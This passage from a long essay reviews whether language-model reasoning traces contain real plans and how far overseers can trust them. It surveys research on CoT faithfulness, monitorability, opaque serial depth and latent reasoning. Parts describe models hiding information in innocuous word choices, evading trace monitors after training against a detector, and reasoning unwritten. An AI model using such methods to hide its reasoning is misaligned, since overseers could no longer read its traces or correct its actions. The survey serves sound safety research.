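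By March 2023, MIRI had ended the large prizes and was paying new authors $10 a step. It stopped recruiting that October and closed the project on 31 May 2024 with a one-line notice, without giving a reason. OpenAI released the preview of o1 less than four months later.

### Words as a trace of thought

In June 2022, while the project was still recruiting authors, Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt its premise. Item 32 of *AGI Ruin*, his numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, includes the sentence "Words only trace our real thoughts." He argued that people write down only the surface of their thinking, so no dataset contains the processes underneath, and a machine cannot learn them by direct imitation. He thought it was hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely on human words.

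This continues Yudkowsky's 2002 argument that inner speech leaves out most of what produces it. He allowed that a system could become powerful by imitating words if it contained "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", but he thought it would then no longer really be imitating human thought. This exception makes the claim hard to test. If a model trained on text reasons well, someone who accepts the argument can reply that the model has developed some other way of thinking and only writes like a person. Reasoning models don't test the claim cleanly either, because their developers train them with rewards as well as on human text.

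He explained in other entries why he expected little safety from readable thoughts. In number 33 he suggested that whatever goes on inside GPT-3 is probably too alien to translate well into human ideas. In number 27 he argued that if developers penalize a model during training for bad thoughts that a detector finds, the penalty favours models with fewer bad thoughts but also models whose bad thoughts the detector misses.

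Number 30 repeats part of his case against tool AI. If people can fully check a plan before anyone carries it out, the plan can't depend on much that they don't already know, and he thought no such plan would be enough to prevent disaster. So even an honest, readable plan might not help. The objection applies whether or not the machine thinks in words.

### Thinking out loud as a safety method

Tamera Lanham, a machine learning engineer who had moved into AI safety, was more hopeful. In *Externalized reasoning oversight*, posted on 3 August 2022, she proposed making language models think out loud so that people could supervise their thinking. Models could already think out loud, and chain-of-thought prompting and similar methods had by then produced record results on several reasoning tests, including 50.3% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

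Her proposal depended on three conditions:

- Researchers need tests that show whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, so that reasoning they would disapprove of couldn't go unnoticed.
- Developers need to build models that pass those tests and are still good enough to compete with others.
- Overseers need to read the reasoning and stop the model, or retrain it, when they disapprove.

For the second condition, Lanham suggested building models with fewer layers. A shallow model can do less before it writes a token, so it has to rely more on what it writes. She also suggested training a second network to predict the answer from the model's internal numbers partway through its reasoning, then training the first model to make that prediction fail. If those numbers don't yet contain the answer, the model presumably still needs the remaining steps. But the model might instead have learned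 to store the answer where the second network can't find it, and Lanham called the idea far from a complete solution.

She shared Yudkowsky's worry about training against a detector, and warned that a model might start to hide messages in innocent-looking text.

One reader objected that a dangerous AI might never think about harming people. Humans have driven many species to extinction by changing their surroundings without thinking about them. An AI designing a power plant could write thousands of honest lines about it, and the overseers would have to work out for themselves that the plant would poison them. The reader also cited several entries of *AGI Ruin*, including the one about words. Lanham answered that she was trying to prevent deception and power-seeking, not every kind of disaster.

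Another reader thought that some decisions are much easier to make than to justify, so a model that has to explain everything would be at a disadvantage outside subjects like mathematics and programming. That reader also predicted that if developers rewarded correct conclusions, a model's written reasoning would drift from ordinary English, because the model could pack more information into each word than people do.

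Lanham went on to measure the problem in a study of the faithfulness of written reasoning, published in July 2023. She also co-wrote *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which tested models that break a question into sub-questions, as Ought had asked people to do.

### Roger's forecast

Fabien Roger, another AI safety researcher, proposed three hypotheses in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023): the first AGIs would have language models at their core, such a model couldn't find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single pass through its layers, and it would solve complex tasks by writing English text. He estimated a probability of about 20% that all three would be true if AGI arrived before 2030.

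He based the second claim on counting steps. A model's layers run one after another, so a model with 100 layers can do at most 100 steps in a row before it writes a token. Roger expected models to stay below 2,000 layers until 2030, because deeper ones would cost too much to train. A human neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and people need minutes to think of a complicated deception, so thinking of one takes more than 100,000 steps in a row.

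Writing raises the limit. If the 100-layer model writes 4,000 tokens and only one in ten contributes anything, it can still take 400 × 100 = 40,000 steps.

A model that writes out its thoughts could still write them in a private code. Roger thought a model would use English because it learns most of what it knows, including how to reason, from human text. To use a language of its own, it would have to learn to read, write and think in that language from rewards alone, and rewards give much less information than text does.

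A system could also pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without choosing words, which is a form of latent reasoning. Choosing a word discards most of those numbers, but Roger considered this an advantage because it keeps what matters, removes noise and commits the model to one line of thought. The chosen word is also the kind of input the model has seen throughout its training.

He also explained how each claim might fail. Developers might find designs that allow many more steps inside the model. An AI that was extraordinarily good at hacking might defeat humanity without much planning. Training with rewards might be powerful enough to produce a better language than English, or to make a scratchpad unnecessary.

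Roger used the word "translucent" because he didn't expect the text to be fully transparent. Fine-tuning could teach a model to hide information in ordinary sentences. For example, the model might write "large" when a number is even and "big" when it is odd, then use the difference later without readers noticing. Developers might tolerate this if it made the answers more accurate. He wanted researchers to learn how to detect such codes, and to find training methods too weak to create them.

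## Whether reasoning traces contain plans

Roger expected in 2023 that language models would solve complex tasks by writing English text, and the reasoning models released since 2024 largely do. Their traces contain goals, options and revisions, so they look far more like a classical planner's work than anything AIXI or a logical inductor produces. But the models learned to write this way because it led to right answers, not because anyone built a planner into them.

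### How a model learns to write a trace

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) call a language model's trace a scaffold for further reasoning, because the model takes its own trace as input as it writes. They also cite a proof that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can solve a larger class of problems if they write out intermediate steps first.

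Wei and colleagues got models to write out their reasoning in 2022 by prompting alone, and developers then began training models to do it. Kempt and Lavie write that training often starts with step-by-step solutions written by people, which the model learns to imitate. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model tries problems, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring text. In mathematics and programming, a program can score an attempt by checking the answer.

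Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a geometry problem and 4 reach the right answer. Training makes the text of those 4 a little more likely and the text of the other 12 a little less likely. If 3 of the 4 contain a line such as "wait, that can't be right", but only 2 of the 12 do, the model will stop to check itself slightly more often. Over many problems, occasional checking can become regular. But the score applies to the whole attempt, so training can also strengthen phrases that didn't help.

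In January 2025, a few months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with complete traces that anyone could read. Much of the research on traces uses R1 and similar models, because most commercial models return only summaries.

### Subgoals, backtracking and checking

The case that reasoning traces revive classical deliberation starts from their resemblance to earlier problem solving. The students Newell and Simon studied set themselves goals, tried rules and gave up on some of them, and so did the program General Problem Solver (GPS). Reasoning models do the same in their traces and also check their results.

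Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, measured how much of each activity appears in models' responses. They used categories that Alan Schoenfeld, who studies mathematics education, had developed from videotapes of people thinking aloud. They gave 100 mathematics problems to 15 models and used GPT-5 to sort the 410,991 sentences in the responses into eight kinds. GPT-5's labels matched human annotators' labels on about 86% of a test sample. The table compares R1 with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

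| Kind of sentence | R1, average tokens per problem | GPT-4o, average tokens per problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing the problem | 2,844 | 156 |
| Planning (committing to a strategy) | 524 | 89 |
| Carrying out steps | 3,363 | 281 |
| Exploring (trying out tentative ideas) | 852 | 18 |
| Verifying | 940 | 33 |
| Everything, including other kinds | 9,250 | 690 |

R1 wrote about 13 times as much as GPT-4o overall, but 47 times as much exploration and 28 times as much verification. Planning made up a smaller share of R1's text than of GPT-4o's. Across the reasoning models, planning sentences became rarer as a trace went on but continued past the opening lines, so the models did not simply write a complete plan and then carry it out. The models were more likely to re-examine the problem after a tentative idea in correct solutions, and tended to continue without doing so in incorrect ones.

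Language models can also follow the method of GPS when prompted to. Li and Kingsford (2026), in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, wrote a prompt instructing a model to use means-ends analysis and to write out the complete new state after every step. They tested this on 189 liquid-mixing problems. In an easy one, the model has to fill a vessel with 5 litres that are 40% one liquid, 40% another and 20% a third. If each liquid is available in pure form, the model should pour 2, 2 and 1 litres. In the hardest problems, the liquids must pass through intermediate vessels, and the model has to decide what to mix in them.

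Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 77.8% of the problems with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 94.5% with means-ends analysis. On the problems with intermediate vessels, its score rose from 33.3% to 87.4%. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 74.3% to 78.5% overall. Some failures of the ordinary methods came from errors in tracking the state. For example, an older model emptied a vessel and later poured from it again.

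Li and Kingsford turned off the models' trained reasoning modes so that these wouldn't interfere with the prompts. Their results therefore show that a language model can carry out means-ends analysis in English and benefit from it, but they don't show that reasoning models do this unprompted.

People also disagree about what the resemblance means. Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers have found intermediate symbolic representations inside language models, which suggests that something like classical symbols can form without anyone designing them. Kempt and Lavie argue that reasoning models have shown that many tasks don't require symbolic reasoning. On their view, a system can reason by imitating a person thinking out loud, testing what it has written and trying again.

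Whether reasoning traces contain plans is hard to settle from answers alone. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers had a language model edit a few lines of a correct program, and kept the edited version only if it gave exactly the same wrong answer as a particular person or model. This reproduced about half of the errors, for both people and models. One edited program chose the rightmost object instead of the least common one, a rule that works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

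LeGris and colleagues do not claim that these programs describe how anyone arrived at a rule. A neural network whose errors match a short symbolic program may contain nothing like that program.

### A trace beside a STRIPS plan

We can compare a reasoning trace with STRIPS more directly on the problem where the robot has to get a box from room R2 into R1. Here is an invented trace, with the closest part of STRIPS's work beside each sentence.

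| Sentence in the trace | Closest part of STRIPS's work |
| --- | --- |
| "I need a box in R1, but the only one is in R2." | The goal, and the failed proof that shows what is missing |
| "The robot could push it through D1, but it would have to be in R2 first." | PUSHTHRU, with its unmet precondition as a subgoal |
| "Could it pull the box from where it is? No, it can't reach." | None, because STRIPS has no operator for pulling |
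| "So it should go through D1 and then push the box back through." | GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2), then PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) |
| "Check: after the first step the robot is in the same room as the box, so the push will work." | The updated list of statements, from which STRIPS proves that the push is possible |

The trace contains a goal, but the model has no separate place to store it. STRIPS kept its goal as a formula that the search could not change. A language model reads the user's request and its own later writing about that request in the same stream of text. If it miscopied the goal halfway through as "a box in R2", both versions would be in its input, and no fixed rule would make it follow the right one. The trace also can't show whether training has given the model a further, internal objective, a possibility that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

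The fourth sentence is clearly a plan. The model stores it in the sense that it stays in the model's input, so a model controlling a robot could look back at it before each action, much as PLANEX consulted its table. But unlike PLANEX, which could act only on what was in the table, a model can depart from its plan, for a good reason or by mistake. Many traces have no such sentence. In a trace about algebra, the steps are usually the calculation itself, so nobody has to carry them out afterwards.

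The trace also contains a search, since the model tries an option and rejects it. STRIPS could choose only from the operators its programmers had supplied, while a model can consider anything it can describe. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested how much this matters by giving 134 simulated household tasks to Fast Downward, a classical planner, with some goals worded in terms missing from the planner's description of the possible actions. Fast Downward solved all 59 tasks whose terms were in that description and none of the other 75, which involved heating, cleaning or cooling something. A planner based on a language model solved 98.5% of the 134.

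This freedom means the plan may not work. STRIPS could add the push to its plan only after proving that the push's preconditions held, so the plan was guaranteed to work if its description of the world was right. A model can write a plan that would leave the robot on the wrong side of the door, then confidently confirm that the plan works.

Some systems add a more conventional search outside the language model. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) describes methods that keep several unfinished lines of reasoning, use a language model to estimate how promising each one is, and backtrack when one fails. Such a system stores a search tree. An ordinary trace is a single text, so to return to an earlier idea, the model has to find it in that text.

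A better record of the search doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave small open models files for listing the states still to explore, the states already visited and the dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use the files properly were no more accurate overall than with an ordinary trace.

### How far ahead the models look

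Even when a trace contains a search, the model may not use all of it to decide. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They used four-in-a-row, a game in which players take turns putting pieces anywhere on a board of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. They held a tournament between 27 models and studied 9,696 traces from the 14 models whose complete traces they could read.

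GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree of the moves the model had considered, the replies it expected, its answers to those replies, and so on. A person did the same for 140 of the traces. The two sets of trees had a similarity score of 0.956, where 1 means identical.

Models that searched more won more often. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, played at two settings that differed only in how much it reasoned, and it won more at the higher one. But the searches were shallow. No model looked more than 1.78 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, while earlier research had estimated 4 to 6 for people. The comparison is rough, because that research inferred people's searches from the moves they chose, not from anything they said. Models that considered more first moves also won more, but once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, looking further ahead made no clear difference.

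They then asked which parts of the tree explained the final choice. Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 8 points, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to 2. Move B looks worth 5 and is still worth 5 after the best reply. A player who uses the whole tree will choose B, while a short-sighted player will choose A. For every model they could analyse, the short-sighted rule predicted the moves better. When only one of the two rules was right, it was the short-sighted rule 1,236 times and the whole-tree rule 512 times.

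This result could be misleading on its own, because a trace may follow one move several steps ahead and another not at all, making the moves' values hard to compare. Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They cut the discussion of the chosen move out of traces from three models and had each model choose again from what remained. The models changed their moves in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns. When the researchers put back only the paragraphs about the move itself and its immediate consequences, the figures fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

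The models used their written search to choose a move, but hardly used its deeper parts. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable a few moves ahead. They tested only one game, and their models were from the generation of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, so today's strongest models may well make better use of their written search.

### Language models against classical planners

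Early language models were very bad at formal planning. A common test was Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of lettered blocks, moving one block at a time and only when nothing is on top of it. The best models can now solve problems with more than a few blocks, but *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) still repeats the finding that standard models fail at them, even if they write out their steps.

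*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models with classical planners on 360 new tasks in eight areas from the 2023 International Planning Competition. It was first published in November 2025 and later expanded to include newer models. The models received each task in PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems that builds on STRIPS, and had to write a plan without tools. A separate program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory for each task.

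Corrêa and colleagues also repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string, much as McDermott had recommended in 1976.

| System | Tasks solved out of 360 | Tasks solved with scrambled names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (the best classical planner tested) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (a widely used classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
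| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The tasks were far harder than those in the older tests. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45, compared with 29 for Scorpion Maidu. GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps. The models were weaker in some other areas, such as tasks about planetary rovers, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

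Scrambled names make no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 tasks. It sometimes recognized a familiar puzzle from its structure, which may have helped, but this happened in only four of the eight areas. In the other four, it lost just 7 of the 141 tasks it had solved with the original names. So the best models can plan with meaningless symbols, although they do better with words they know.

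A valid plan doesn't prove that a model searched for it the way STRIPS does. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works and takes very little search, because it doesn't look for ways to use the existing stacks. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, including long ones like these. They think classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. Classical planners also need far less computing power, often taking seconds on one ordinary processor, while R1 needs over 1,000 GB of graphics memory to run.

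Huang and colleagues looked for specific weaknesses behind such overall scores. They gave small open models 1,040 questions about planning problems and found two separate abilities. One was checking whether an action is possible and what it would change. The other was reasoning about the whole problem, including whether a situation can ever arise and which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. In the box problem, for example, the robot has to be in R2 at some point. Accuracy rose with model size and trace length on the first kind of question but hardly at all on the second. The largest model had 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), so the weakness may not extend to the models that now compete with classical planners.

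The two approaches also work well together. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a language model translates a problem from ordinary language into PDDL, and a classical planner then solves it. This method solved 89.6% of the test problems, compared with 74.5% when a language model reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself. The language model supplies the operators that programmers once had to write by hand, and the planner ensures that the plan follows from them.

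### Model traces and people thinking aloud

Newell and Simon compared GPS with a handful of students. Li, Kargupta and colleagues made a similar comparison on a much larger scale in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), with about 192,000 traces from 18 models. The current version of the paper has 1,346 records of people thinking aloud, up from 54 in the first version. These records cover 30 problems that the models also solved. The researchers looked for 28 elements of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, working backwards from a goal and recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge.

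The models used nearly all of these elements, but not in the same way as people. They usually began to build a solution before they had worked out what the problem involved. Their traces also remained highly coherent when they went wrong, whereas people who went wrong became less coherent and talked more about their own uncertainty. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), which had models continue students' spoken reasoning, likewise describes the continuations as too coherent, verbose and confident.

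In the small first comparison, the models worked backwards from the goal more often than people did, and in that respect were closer to STRIPS. People showed clear awareness of their own thinking in 49% of records, compared with 19% for models.

One of the problems was a well-known puzzle about covering a chessboard with dominoes when two opposite corners are missing. A participant took 166 tokens to explain that the missing corners are the same colour, while every domino covers one black square and one white one, so the dominoes can't fit. R1 used 7,632 tokens and also concluded that the task was impossible, but its reasoning included the false claim that the squares on a diagonal alternate in colour. It checked its work repeatedly and still used this claim in its final argument. The annotators often saw models return to claims they had already checked without using the result of the earlier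 check.

Models can organize their reasoning better than they usually do. Li, Kargupta and colleagues told them to follow a sequence of steps common in successful traces. For a dilemma, this meant identifying the conflicting values, listing ways to resolve the conflict and then considering where each would lead. The strongest models improved by 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas, but weaker ones got worse.

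Some similarities extend beyond the choice of steps. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that the length of R1's traces helps predict how accurately people answer the same everyday reasoning problems. This could mean that R1 and people find similar things difficult. But R1 learned from text that people wrote, including many explanations of how to solve problems, so its traces would probably resemble human reasoning to some extent even if it produced them in a completely different way. Newell and Simon's comparison had a similar weakness.

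## Whether the written words do the reasoning

PLANEX read Shakey's actions from a stored table, so deleting the line PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) would have stopped the robot from pushing the box. The effect of deleting a line from a reasoning trace is harder to predict. In Chen and colleagues' four-in-a-row experiment, models often chose a different move after the paragraphs about their original move were deleted, so those paragraphs affected the result. But *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, reports that Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. A reader can't tell by looking at a trace which steps affected the answer.

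### Four properties of a trace

In a November 2026 paper on overseeing models through their traces, Li and colleagues separate four properties that people often confuse. The invented trace about the train to York, in which the model rejected the 9:15 and chose the 8:45, can illustrate them.

- Visibility: an observer can read the trace. If the company showed only the answer, the reasoning would exist but users couldn't see it.
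- Mechanistic faithfulness: the steps reflect the computation behind the answer. The trace would be unfaithful if the model had picked the 8:45 only because the user mentioned it, and the arrival times had no influence.
- Mechanistic localizability: researchers can find a compact part of the model that controls the behaviour. They might find a small pattern of internal numbers that represents the 10:40 deadline, and get the model to choose a later train by changing it.
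- Behavioural monitorability: a reader, human or machine, can detect or predict some behaviour from the trace or the answer better than a simple guess would. For example, a reader might notice that the model forgot the walk from the station and predict that it will recommend a train that arrives too late.

The STRIPS plan had all four properties. Anyone could print it, PLANEX acted on it, it was stored in a known table, and a reader could use it to tell where the robot would go next. Li and colleagues' case studies show how some of these properties can occur without the others in language models.

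Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B, a small open model, look for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They found the pattern of internal numbers that best indicated whether an analysis identified a flaw, and held that pattern at its average value while the model worked on 59 of the tasks. The model changed its verdict on 15 of them, compared with between 5 and 11 when they interfered with random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step reflects something the model uses.

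They then gave the 59 analyses to a jury of three OpenAI models, along with the code and a reference answer. The jury's grades matched the human ones 42% of the time, while a jury that called every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted an analysis that the human experts rejected. DeepSeek-14B had written that null characters hidden in a text would make a program reserve too little memory for copying it. That can't happen, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. Two people with the same material agreed moderately well, so the jury's failure was due more to its ability than to missing information.

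In the other study, the monitor succeeded, but the mechanism is unknown. Li and colleagues gave the model 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. On a question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, the model correctly chose pilgrimages, but it switched to trade routes when the prompt attributed that answer to a Stanford professor. The monitor, GPT-5.4, correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether the model had switched. However, it also had the correct answers, and a rule that ignored the traces did equally well.

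Li and colleagues tried seven times to find where in the model the hint caused the wrong answer. Each time, they copied internal numbers from the run without the hint into the run with it, but they found no place where this reliably restored the right answer. This doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful, since the mechanism may be spread across the model. In the selected cases, 73% of the traces mentioned the expert, but a mention doesn't establish how much the expert's opinion mattered.

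### Why long reasoning has to pass through words

The design of transformers gives the best general reason to think that the written words do some of the reasoning. When a transformer computes layer 40 for a new token, it can read what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 40 or above. Results therefore only move up through the layers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that the only exception is the token the model has just written, which enters at the bottom layer when the model computes the next token.

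Some long calculations can avoid this limit. A machine can add 1,000 numbers in 10 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the 500 results in pairs, and so on. But in a treasure hunt with 1,000 clues, where each clue gives the location of the next, extra helpers don't save time because nobody can start on clue 500 early. A transformer with too few layers for such a chain needs its scratchpad to follow it.

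*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measurement. It defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of operations in a network's computation between one readable point and the next, where each operation takes at most two numbers. Adding 1,000 numbers has a depth of 10, because pairs can be added in parallel. The paper calculates upper bounds on this depth for Google's open Gemma 3 models, treating tokens as the readable points.

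| Model | Upper bound with the longest possible text |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The length of the text hardly matters, since doubling it adds only 20 operations for the largest model. On a similar measure, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) found no open model with written reasoning that scored above 17,000.

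These numbers are upper limits on how much unwritten reasoning a model can do in sequence, not estimates of how much it does. Many of the operations in each layer go toward computing long sums, so 11,662 operations amount to far fewer steps of reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve one standard kind of planning problem, in which actions have uncertain results. They would therefore expect a model to struggle to do much planning before it writes anything.

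Accuracy figures from *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) fit the argument. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov trained versions of a small Llama model with and without written steps. On school mathematics, the model got 61.9% right with the steps and 25.5% without them. On everyday knowledge questions, which depend less on long chains of steps, it got 62.9% right with them and 68.3% without.

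But the argument shows only that information must pass through the tokens, not that the model uses them with the meanings a reader would give them. Sheffield and colleagues count a model's tokens as readable if the model first learned from material that people can understand, even if later training has garbled its traces. They chose this rule so that developers could calculate a model's depth before training it. A low depth therefore doesn't guarantee that people can read the trace.

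### Right answers with invalid steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* tests how wrong a language model's written steps can be while its answer is still right. The researchers trained small models on artificial word problems. A program can check every step because it has a record of which quantities the step should use.

Suppose a version of one of these problems has 21 manatees in a marsh, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (part of the gut). The model has to work out how many organs each manatee has. If it adds the 18 ilea to the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, it still gets the right answer, 39, but the program marks the trace as invalid.

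The researchers trained their main model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On new problems of 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems of 23 operations, the figure was 31.6%, or 750 of 2,376. About half of those 750 traces had no errors of format or arithmetic, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

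They also trained models on damaged traces and on no traces at all.

| Traces in the training data | Correct answers, 15 operations | Correct answers, 23 operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The models learned to write the scrambled openings themselves, so none of their traces was valid. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, a model still solved three times as many 15-operation problems as one that wrote no trace, so its tokens were clearly useful even though nobody could have followed the opening. But the scrambled part contained the right names and numbers, and the rest was in order, so the model may have used much of the same information as a reader would. A model that wrote traces from other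 problems, which contained nothing relevant, did slightly worse than one that wrote no trace.

The study doesn't measure faithfulness, since a model that really did add manatees to ilea would have faithfully recorded a bad step. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, and the researchers think it would be unjustified to apply their figures directly to leading systems.

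### The objection to calling traces thoughts

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who co-wrote that study, objects to calling traces thoughts at all. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "intermediate tokens" and base much of their case on their group's experiments.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on mazes, each paired with a record, or trace, of a standard search algorithm solving it. Models solved new mazes about as well when every training trace came from the wrong maze as when the traces matched. Models trained on complicated mazes also wrote extremely long traces for open spaces with no walls, where the algorithm would have had almost nothing to do. In another experiment, smaller models learned more from DeepSeek-R1's rambling traces than from tidier ones that people found easier to understand.

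Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace may work as extra prompt text that makes a right answer more likely, regardless of what the trace means to a reader. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares this to mumbling to jog one's memory. The essay also describes a 2024 experiment by William Merrill and others at New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable trace.

This is a good reason not to take a fluent trace as proof of sound reasoning. The group also found that people who saw a trace were more likely to accept a wrong answer. But the proposal explains less about long problems, where traces from the wrong problem did not help the models working on manatees. Dots have a similar limitation, because a dot that the model would write in any case carries no result from the top layer back to the bottom. It can only give the model more room for parallel work.

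Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that when a model writes "aha", the word can't signal a sudden insight, because the model has no internal state of that kind to change. Research on what happens inside models makes this harder to accept as a general claim, though it doesn't show that any particular "aha" reflects a sudden insight.

### Steps that models represent but don't write

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), researchers at Anthropic looked for patterns of internal numbers that make a model more likely to write a particular word, immediately or later. They could then list the words a model was ready to use at any point, and swap one pattern for another.

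Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The pattern for "spider" was active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

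The same method revealed a small plan in Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The pattern for "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

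Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another tool, which found a model's plan to end a couplet with "rabbit". One copy of the model learns to describe the model's internal numbers in English, and another learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description. A description that allows a close reconstruction presumably contains much of what the numbers represent. But the descriptions sometimes include made-up details, such as phrases that aren't in the text the model was reading, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

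These findings support part of Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that words only trace real thoughts, because a model can keep a target and work towards it without writing down the target or the steps. Models may also omit or conceal considerations that affect what they do. But these examples of unwritten reasoning are short. In one of the longer ones, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order through successive layers.

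The Anthropic researchers also removed the ten most active patterns at each point. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify text and answer simple factual questions, but in the most severe version of the test its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less harm if the model wrote out its working than if it answered directly. The researchers think writing down intermediate results reduces the model's need to hold them internally. This is good evidence that written words do some of the reasoning, and it comes from a large commercial model rather than one built for an experiment.

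### Reasoning without words

Models need to reason in writing because of their design, which developers can change. When a model picks one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the choice carries at most about 17 bits of information, although the final layer has produced thousands of numbers. With latent reasoning, a model can pass those numbers to its next step directly. Astral Codex Ten calls this internal language "neuralese".

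Wang and colleagues built roughly 1-billion-parameter models that feed the final layer's numbers back to the first layer along with the chosen token. These models matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter traces.

Sheffield and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this could matter. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers in each internal state and a text of S tokens, it is roughly:

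```
opaque serial depth = L × (4 × log2(d) + log2(S) + 17)
```

A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 4,096 numbers in each state and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. If it passed its internal state along for 1,000 tokens, its depth would be about 4.9 million. An ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens can do a chain of calculations about as long, but it has to put some of the intermediate results into words.

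OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has made this a practical concern, because its traces are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

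Without written reasoning, a model would be harder to read but not completely opaque. Ferreira and colleagues compared written and latent reasoning by giving small models hints that contained the correct answer, then trying to detect when a hint had changed the result. Overall, the most reliable method for both kinds of reasoning was a classifier that used the model's internal numbers as it gave its answer. Reading the written steps was equally reliable only in mathematics, where a model that relies on a hint may write steps that don't lead to its answer. The two versions that used latent reasoning solved 55.5% and 56.1% of the school mathematics problems, somewhat fewer than the version with written steps.

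### Readable text and readable reasoning

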